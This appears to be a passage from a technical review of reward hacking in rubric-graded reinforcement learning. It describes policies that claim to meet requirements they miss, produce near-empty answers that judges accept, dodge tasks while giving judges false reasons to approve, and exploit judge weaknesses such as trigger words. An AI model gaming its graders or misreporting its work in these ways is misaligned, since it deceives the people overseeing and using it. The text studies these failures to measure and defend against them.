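*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The reward was 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a claim that persuaded the judge to pass the last remaining criterion could raise the reward from 0 to 1.

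They trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with the experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires that the last sentence not be cut off. Because the reward was all or nothing, a response that failed either criterion received no reward.

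In one example, a user wanted an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the untrained judge wrote one with 14, claimed a "total of 5 exclamation points used", and then rewrote the invitation several times while discussing the count. The policy trained with the better judge wrote a clean invitation and made no claims about it, but still used ten exclamation points.

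The two added criteria had a similarly limited effect in the team's other example. A kindergarten teacher asked for number jokes and wanted about half of them to involve fruit or vegetables. Without the added criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, and finished by saying that about half the jokes involved fruit or vegetables, although four of the five did. With the criteria, the notes disappeared, but all five jokes involved fruit or vegetables.

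He and colleagues write that the two criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments. The examples support a narrower conclusion, that the policy stopped claiming its responses met the requirements. Removing a false claim helps the reader, who would otherwise have to discover the mistake behind it, but penalizing the claim doesn't make the policy meet the requirement.

Fixed criteria also catch this trick only if someone has already noticed it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives self-praise as a reason to write new criteria during training. According to the paper, sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant" often persuade a judge that the advice is relevant.

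Their method compares the current policy's answers with those of a control model, either the original model or a slightly earlier version of the policy. For each prompt, another language model examines eight pairs of answers and turns the differences into new criteria. It is instructed to favour criteria that separate useful answers from those "gaming the system".

Comparing the current policy's answers with a control model's should reveal self-praise if only the current policy has begun to do it. If the control is a recent version of the policy, both answers may contain self-praise, and the comparison could miss it. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks, but Rezaei and colleagues don't report whether self-praise became less common.

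In *CARE* (2026), a model compares the policy's answer with a very good reference answer and explicitly checks for gaming before considering any other difference in quality. If it finds gaming, it writes a rigid yes-or-no constraint labeled "Resist". The constraint must name the unwanted pattern and give a concrete example, since a judge can't reliably apply a rule against anything merely "unnecessary". That precision makes the constraint easier to enforce, but it may also make it easier for a policy to get around the constraint by rewording its answer.

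### Asking the judge for a quotation

A judge that is required to quote evidence has to find the passage that meets the criterion, so it doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases. For the narrated derivation, the best it can quote is "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", which contains no derivation. For the outline, the best it can quote is an instruction to the reader.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the new instructions lowered the mean by 0.407, and checking the quotations afterwards lowered it by only 0.018. The requirement to quote may still have been important, because having to look for supporting text while grading may have led the judge to reject claims it would otherwise have accepted. The same instructions also told the judge to ignore bare claims, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

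For its final comparisons between models, the team used a more detailed version with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge gives two verdicts on each criterion, one as an ordinary grader and one that excludes shortcuts. A script checks that each quotation matches the cited line exactly, including punctuation. This version is fairer to answers that mix self-praise with real content than a score of zero for any self-praise, because a boastful sentence doesn't cancel the real content.

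An answer can still sometimes get credit for a criterion it only claims to meet. The judge may withdraw credit only when it is highly confident that the answer is gaming the rubric, so doubtful cases keep their points. The judge also doesn't have to quote anything for criteria that concern the whole answer, such as whether it is well organized.

The larger gap is that a quotation shows only that the text is there. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to explain how heat changes the pH of water, and the policy writes, "Auto-ionization releases heat, so the pH rises as water warms." Both claims are wrong, but the judge can quote the sentence exactly, and the script will confirm the match. The GPT-4o-mini instructions even rule out penalizing ordinary mistakes or hallucinations. This makes sense for a test meant to separate gaming from error, but it means a high score isn't evidence that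 an answer is correct.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses questions that the evidence can't answer, and has an attacker replace the honest response with a confident one. In one example, the attacker states that a "preventive probability" is exactly 0.0%. This response scored 64 points higher than the honest one, even though a machine-checkable certificate shows that the statement isn't justified. This is a single recorded case, so it doesn't show how often the attack works. Requiring a quotation wouldn't have stopped this attack, since the false figure is in the text.

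A policy trained against a quotation requirement might therefore go from claiming that it had given an explanation to inventing one. Wang and colleagues applied the requirement only after training, so their results don't show whether this would happen. If it did, the reader could be worse off, because an invented explanation is harder to recognize than a missing one.

Judges can guard against this by checking the quality of the content as well as its presence. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, tells its judge to look for specific, correct and adequately supported facts, and to give little credit for general background. A separate step compares each cited claim with its source and, if the claim cites several pages, with all of them together. That would catch a report that attributes an invented figure to a real page. It wouldn't help with the Boltzmann problem,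 where there may be no source and the judge has to check the algebra.

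## Exploiting the errors of weaker judges

Training can turn any consistent mistake by a judge into a source of reward. Accepting an answer's claim that it meets a criterion is one such mistake. Another is crediting a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part. If a judge often does this, the policy can learn to meet only one part.

Exploiting a weaker judge's errors can look like legitimate variety in answers. An answer may meet a criterion in unusual words that one judge credits and a stricter one doesn't. A disagreement between two judges therefore doesn't prove gaming, so researchers have to look at how the disagreements change during training.

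### Why developers train with cheap judges

Training requires many verdicts from the judge. In one medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times, writing 16 answers per prompt each time, for a total of about a million answers. With around 26 criteria per prompt, the judge gave roughly 26 million verdicts. The team notes that GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

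Judges that reason before they answer need even more compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used four eight-GPU machines to train a policy and another four to run its judge.

Developers can save money by having the judge check many criteria in one call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that this reduced accuracy much more on coding tasks than on research reports, where it made little difference.

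A small, fast judge can work as well as a larger, slower one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small classifier to read verdicts from the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B, instead of asking the model to write them. With this judge, a policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts took 10.7 times as long and produced a policy that scored 0.594. They trained the classifier on GPT-4o's verdicts, however, so it may have inherited some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

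### How often judges are wrong

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested possible judges on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table compares each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of a three-model reference panel. "Wrongly credited" criteria are those the judge passed but the panel failed, as a percentage of all criteria. In the remaining disagreements, the judge failed criteria that the panel passed.

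| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
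| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The team chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge for its training runs and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

An error rate of 10% is a percentage of all criteria, so it understates the share of a judge's credits that are wrong when the policy fails most criteria, as the untrained policy did. The panel judged that it met between 25% and 30% of the medical criteria by weight. Out of 100 medical criteria, the policy might meet 27. GPT-4o-mini would credit about 20 of those and another 10 that the policy didn't meet, so about a third of its credits would be wrong before training began. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is about 17%.

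The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1) in both domains, and the panel's members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, some of its apparent errors may be the panel's.

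### How training amplifies errors

Random errors do fairly little damage. Suppose a judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability $\rho^+$ and wrongly rejects a met one with probability $\rho^-$. If $g^*$ is the correct mark, 1 or 0, the expected mark is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, g^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels the first term. The second term reduces the difference in reward between an answer that meets the criterion and one that doesn't. With the rough medical figures for GPT-4o-mini, $\rho^+$ is 10/73 and $\rho^-$ is 7/27, so the difference is about 60% of what it would be with an error-free judge, but the reward still favours the better answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower the final result when training time is limited.

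A judge's errors are more dangerous when they depend on something in the answer, because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Suppose one answer in 20 has a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. Then 56% of 16-answer groups will contain at least one such answer for GRPO to reinforce. As training makes the feature more common, the judge makes more mistakes.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that checked arithmetic answers to see how they affected learning. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed final accuracy. But when the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so learning stalled.

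Gupta and Joshi also made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. They reported a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" triggered the error, and 0.6% when "python" did. With "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its ordinary reasoning and added the word at the start. With "python", it began writing code with invented output instead of the reasoning that had produced correct answers.

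The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at first but led to a worse policy. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs to a checker each removed the same number of errors but led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points.

A developer could save money by using an accurate judge only occasionally. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker at every tenth step mostly prevented the stalls. Preventing the collapse took a correct checker at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside its correct reasoning. The arithmetic tasks have one right answer and an all-or-nothing reward, so the same schedule might not work for a reward that sums 26 marks.

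### Measuring exploitation during training

To find out whether a policy is learning to exploit its judge, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the judge has just begun to credit. They calculate an exploitation rate in four steps:

1. Collect the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts at two points, 25 training steps apart.
2. Find the criteria that the training judge credits in the later answers but didn't credit in the earlier ones.
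3. Among these, find the criteria that all three reference judges say the later answers don't meet.
4. Divide the total weight of the criteria from step 3 by the total weight of those from step 2.

For criterion $k$ on prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the criterion is newly credited and $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. The rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

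Suppose the policy's earlier answer to the pH question says only that pure water's pH varies with temperature, which earns 10 points. The later answer adds, "This has to do with the thermodynamics of auto-ionization. Always report the temperature along with the pH." The training judge now also credits the 9-point criterion on absorbed heat and the 4-point criterion on reporting the temperature. All three reference judges credit the 4-point criterion but reject the 9-point one, because the answer never says that auto-ionization absorbs heat. The exploitation rate counts only newly credited points, so it is 9/(9 + 4), or 69%.

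The rate would have been zero if even one reference judge had accepted the 9-point criterion, so the team describes its figures as lower bounds.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A rising error rate among newly credited criteria is better evidence of gaming than a high one. Any imperfect judge will wrongly credit some criteria, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B's error rate of 15% to 21% is close to the 17% of credits it would probably have got wrong before the policy was trained. GPT-4o-mini's rate also began near its estimated starting level of a third, but then kept rising.

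The rate can rise because the policy triggers more errors, or because it finds fewer real improvements and errors make up a larger share of its new gains. The second cause probably contributed. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score kept rising throughout, but the reference score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then stopped improving and was 0.360 at step 450.

HealthBench shows the same pattern on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. The table gives scores on 1,000 conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

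| Training step | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain but still finished well above where it began. Training with a weak judge can evidently improve a policy before the policy starts exploiting the judge. The decline is only 1.5 points and comes from a single run, so the final gap between the two judges is the more convincing result.

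Larger policies exploited the weak judge in much the same way. The team repeated the medical run with Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models reached higher reference scores than the 7-billion-parameter model, but in all three cases the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. By the end of training, reference scores were between 0.45 and 1.81 points out of 100 lower than at the best checkpoint. This decline was not visible in the training score, but the team found a warning sign in the policy's output probabilities.

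### What the judges get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs by type of mistake. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's mistake. A smaller model then assigned the sentence to a category. The examples in the table are invented, and most use the baby with a fever.

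| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partly met compound criteria** | **36.0%** | | |
| One required part is missing | 32.9% | Names limpness and trouble breathing as reasons to call an ambulance | Names only limpness |
| A list is too short | 3.1% | Lists three common causes of fever | Lists two |
| **Implied content counted as stated** | **34.6%** | | |
| The judge infers the claim | 17.9% | Tells the parent to go to hospital now | Says fever can be serious at this age |
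| Reason or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | Explains why the baby needs an urgent examination | Says only that the baby needs one |
| **Matching at the wrong level of detail** | **29.4%** | | |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that auto-ionization absorbs heat | Mentions the thermodynamics of auto-ionization |
| A related idea replaces the right one | 8.3% | Explains how to take a rectal temperature | Explains how to use a forehead thermometer |

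The most common mistake happened despite the instruction in the judge's prompt to pass a criterion only if the answer meets every part. The prompt makes an exception for examples introduced by phrases like "such as" or "including", which an answer doesn't have to cover completely. A weak judge might apply that exception too widely, though the team didn't test this.

Some of these mistakes would matter more to the parent than others. A parent who reads that fever can be serious might still wait until morning, so the inferred claim hides a dangerous omission. Listing two causes of fever instead of three probably makes no difference.

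GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The team concludes that these are general weaknesses of rubric judging rather than of one model. That seems plausible, but the method may exaggerate the similarity. GPT-5.4 was told to describe only the logical structure of each failure and leave out the subject matter, which would hide any mistakes specific to medicine or science.

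### Does a better judge solve the problem?

In these experiments, a better judge removed most of the judge error, although judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Other studies show that it can be hard to predict which judge will be better for training.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges, using the same medical rubrics. Each judge gave one rating for the whole rubric. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. In this experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the earlier experiments, encouraged very long answers. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of the answers from the policy it trained reached the limit, and that policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's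 0.266. Much of that drop probably came from the cut-off, since the policy did better when it had room to finish its answers.

Combining two judges helped only when the team used their disagreements to decide which answers to ignore. Averaging the judges' ratings led to a score of 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from training with the better judge alone. When training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

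A judge's size is also a poor guide. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary frontier model all trained policies of similar quality. The paper argues that a judge's general ability matters less than whether it can apply a given rubric reliably and distinguish between answers. In the agreement table, too, GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

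Strong models can also have basic weaknesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

The team then tested ten nearly empty answers on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. Among proprietary models, the most successful of these answers fooled GPT-4o on up to 53.6% of questions in a set and Claude 4 on up to 57.7%.

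Having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts wasn't a reliable defence. It reduced the rate at which the larger Qwen model accepted nearly empty answers to an average of 50.9%, but raised the smaller model's to 40.4%. Retraining the smaller model as a judge worked much better. The team added 20,000 answers to the training data, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained judge accepted only 0.1% of the nearly empty answers and still agreed closely with human graders.

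Retraining a judge on known tricks can still leave it open to others. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study in which such retraining prevented every collapse caused by false positives, but a new search found tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

A rubric should make it harder for nearly empty answers to earn a high reward, because a judge would have to credit them on many specific criteria without finding any content. But Zhao and colleagues tested judges that gave a single verdict, so their results don't show how much a rubric helps.

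### Answers that also fool the reference judge

Liu and colleagues studied whether judges that reason before scoring stay more reliable when used for training. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies on general requests with those models as judges, and had the reference judge score the results.

The judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned the maximum training score, while their reference scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it.

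The team next had the reference judge write a rubric for each request and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge during both its own training and the policies' training. The smaller judge then agreed more closely with the reference judge, but the policies still gamed it. Because it gave one overall score, the result may not apply to judges that score each criterion separately.

The outcome was different with judges that reasoned first, as the table shows. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

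| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's final reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |

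Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how well a judge would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning had lower agreement, but the policies trained with it earned high scores from the reference judge.

The reference scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster. When the team inspected 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to avoid the task, such as writing a requested essay, and to give the judge false reasons to approve of its non-answer. The team rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter this strategy, but the judge still failed to recognize it.

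The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash and preferred the Llama policy's answers 89.6% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts, and the policies based on Qwen models didn't do as well.

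The reference scores may be high because the reasoning judges copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same outputs fooled both. Policies trained against judges that learned to reason by trial and error fooled only the training judge, which fits this explanation. But copying can't explain the results with GPT-4.1, which suggests that some weaknesses are common to many models.

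Longer reasoning by the judge reduced ordinary gaming. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to more gaming than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave better results than either. A developer who wants this protection therefore needs the judge to generate the extra tokens for every answer it scores, and may still end up with a policy that fools the reference judge as well.

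These experiments suggest that although a gap between the training score and the reference score is a sign of judge error, matching scores don't rule it out in general, because the policy may have fooled both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three model families is a stronger check than a single reference judge, and their policies were never trained on the panel's scores or on a judge taught to imitate those scores.

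### Wrong answers that convince several judges

Even the judges on a panel can all miss the same errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school maths problems, for which a program can check every answer. Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to catch.

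After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The acceptance rate did not rise like this when Zhou rewarded correctness instead of the judge's approval, so training on that approval caused the increase.

Other models also accepted the new wrong answers more often. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

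| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even when judges from three model families all had to accept an answer, more than half of the wrong answers passed. When that unanimous verdict was used as the reward, the policy learned to convince all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, also accepted wrong answers more often. These judges are much smaller than the frontier models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, but larger judges may not be independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that their votes were equivalent to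 only about two independent ones.

The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If its accuracy is $a$, and the judge accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $r$ of correct ones, the judge overestimates accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,r$$

The overestimate can never exceed $1-a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy it could reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed 74 points. When the model could reason at length and got 84% of problems right, the overestimate was only 9 points. Rubric training often falls in the low-accuracy range, where the overestimate can be large, since the untrained policy in the medical experiments failed most of its criteria.

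Zhou found that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers to maths problems when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. When it was instead told to recalculate the answer and reject anything doubtful, it accepted 71.9%. The judge could solve these problems, but seeing the policy's solution had led it to agree.

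The remedy works only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because the smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy also depends on having a single answer to compare. A judge could write its own advice for the parent of the feverish baby, but it would still have to decide whether different advice was equally good.

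## Which shortcuts a policy learns first

A judge usually has several weaknesses, each offering a shortcut to a higher score, but a policy doesn't exploit them all at once. A shortcut that appears late can still spread quickly through the policy's answers. Self-praise, for example, can be absent for hundreds of steps and then appear in most answers within another hundred.

### Adding a known weakness to a judge

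In ordinary training it is hard to say when gaming began, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers or which of the judge's biases the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by adding a weakness of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual, which gives a clean score from 0 to 1. The other checks only whether the answer has one chosen feature. The reward is

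$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. With a bonus for self-praise, the 14-point pH answer would score 1.11 if it also called itself comprehensive. A perfect answer without the boast would score only 1.00.

The team tested bonuses for four features: certain words or phrases, a rigid three-part format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, in eight runs with one feature each.

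To date the start of gaming, they tracked two quantities:

- **The bonus collected.** This is the average difference between the reward and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers have the feature.
- **The feature's share of top answers.** A pattern-matching rule counts how many of the highest-scoring answers have the feature.

The team counted gaming as starting at the first step where both quantities pass a threshold. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step. The table also shows the earliest and latest starting steps and an odds ratio, which is explained in the next part.

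| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of gaming (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
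| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

The policy gamed the reward in six of the eight settings. The team suspects that in the other two, it wrote the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus in time. Warm closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks, and so are rigid formats in answers to complex medical questions.

A shortcut that appears late can still do the most harm. Training on HealthBench without any bonus raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy scored 44.4 with a bonus for words, 43.2 with a bonus for tone, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, well below where it started. Self-praise also led to the lowest score on a test of instruction following after training on VerInstruct. These are single runs, and the step counts probably don't carry over to other setups. Huang and colleagues saw self-praise early in uncontrolled training.

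### Shortcuts that accompany good answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the order by asking whether good answers tended to have the feature before gaming began. They looked at the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. If $B$ means that an answer has the feature and $T$ means that it is good, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

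The feature is more common among good answers if the ratio is above 1, and among poor ones if it is below 1. Here is an invented example with 100 good answers and 100 poor ones.

| Feature | Good answers with it | Poor answers with it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewarded word | 22 | 20 | (22/78) ÷ (20/80) = 1.13 |
| Self-praise | 10 | 18 | (10/90) ÷ (18/82) = 0.51 |

GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as the policy learns the task. Suppose good answers have a clean score of 0.8 and poor ones 0.3. Answers with the rewarded word then average 0.56, compared with 0.55 for those without it, so learning the task slightly favours the word even before the bonus is added. Self-praising answers average 0.48 and the rest 0.56, so learning the task discourages self-praise and counteracts the bonus for it.

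Within each task, features with lower odds ratios took hold later, as this explanation predicts. But with only three features per task, the predicted order would appear in both tasks by chance one time in 36. The pattern also doesn't hold across tasks. Words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio of all, but both words and tone took hold sooner on HealthBench. The ratios are also noisy. For format, the ratio was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

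The association also seems too weak to explain such long delays by itself. In the invented example, a bonus of 0.5 would put self-praising answers 0.42 ahead of the others on average, compared with 0.52 for answers with the rewarded word. A lead that is only a fifth smaller is unlikely to make gaming start four times as late. How often the policy produces each feature at the start probably matters too, but the odds ratio doesn't measure this. A feature found in one answer in a thousand can have the same odds ratio as one found in one in five.

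### Why the format shortcut spread slowly

The frequency of five of the six shortcuts rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after gaming began. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct.

The team suspected that the format was harder to produce. They asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times and had the bonus judge check the results. The model succeeded every time with the words, 98.7% of the time with the tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. A failed attempt at the format earns no bonus, so the policy had to get better at writing it before it could earn the bonus reliably. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single difficult feature.

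A larger bonus didn't make the format spread any faster, as the next table shows.

| Size of bonus | Words on HealthBench: start | Steps from 20% to 60% of answers | Format on VerInstruct: start | Steps from 20% to 30% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

Increasing the bonus made gaming start sooner, especially for words, but had much less effect on how fast it spread. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the bonus when answers differ only in whether they have the feature. The size matters when the bonus has to outweigh real differences in quality.

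### Predicting the first loophole before training

A developer would rather know which weakness a policy will find before paying for the training run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers in each training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and $a$ is the probability that the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step at the start of training. The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures only how the reward responds to a trick, whereas exposure also counts how often the policy tries it.

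The team tested the idea on maths problems, with judges that compare each answer with the correct one and either accept or reject it. They used 14 patterns of worthless answer already known to fool some judges. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The team therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They varied the amount of each pattern across three starting policies, which changed $p$ without changing the judge.

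Gaming took hold in 12 of 36 GRPO runs across seven judges. In all 12, the policy first learned the pattern with the highest exposure recorded before training. Choosing the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have predicted this correctly in 6 of those runs, and choosing the one that the policy produced most often would have done so in 2. The judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in one of three.

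Six further runs tested the formula more directly. Each started from a policy with only two planted patterns, chosen so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Here are two of these runs, each with 256 answers per step.

| Run | Pattern | Share of answers ($p$) | Accepted ($a$) | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
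| A | Claims to have a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Claims to have a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In run A, the policy first learned the more common pattern, although the judge accepted it less often. In run B, the policy first learned the less common pattern. Exposure correctly identified which pattern the policy learned first in all six runs.

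The team could also roughly predict when a pattern would take hold. In the main runs, this happened after the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so a pattern that earned rewards twice as fast took hold in about half the time. From this, the team predicted step 82 for run A, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. All six runs fell within their windows, but the windows were wide, and in every run the pattern took hold earlier than the central estimate.

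Blocking one loophole didn't delay exploitation by much. In four runs, the team used a rule to reject one pattern and predicted which other pattern would take hold first. Three of the four predictions were correct. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold first, another took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

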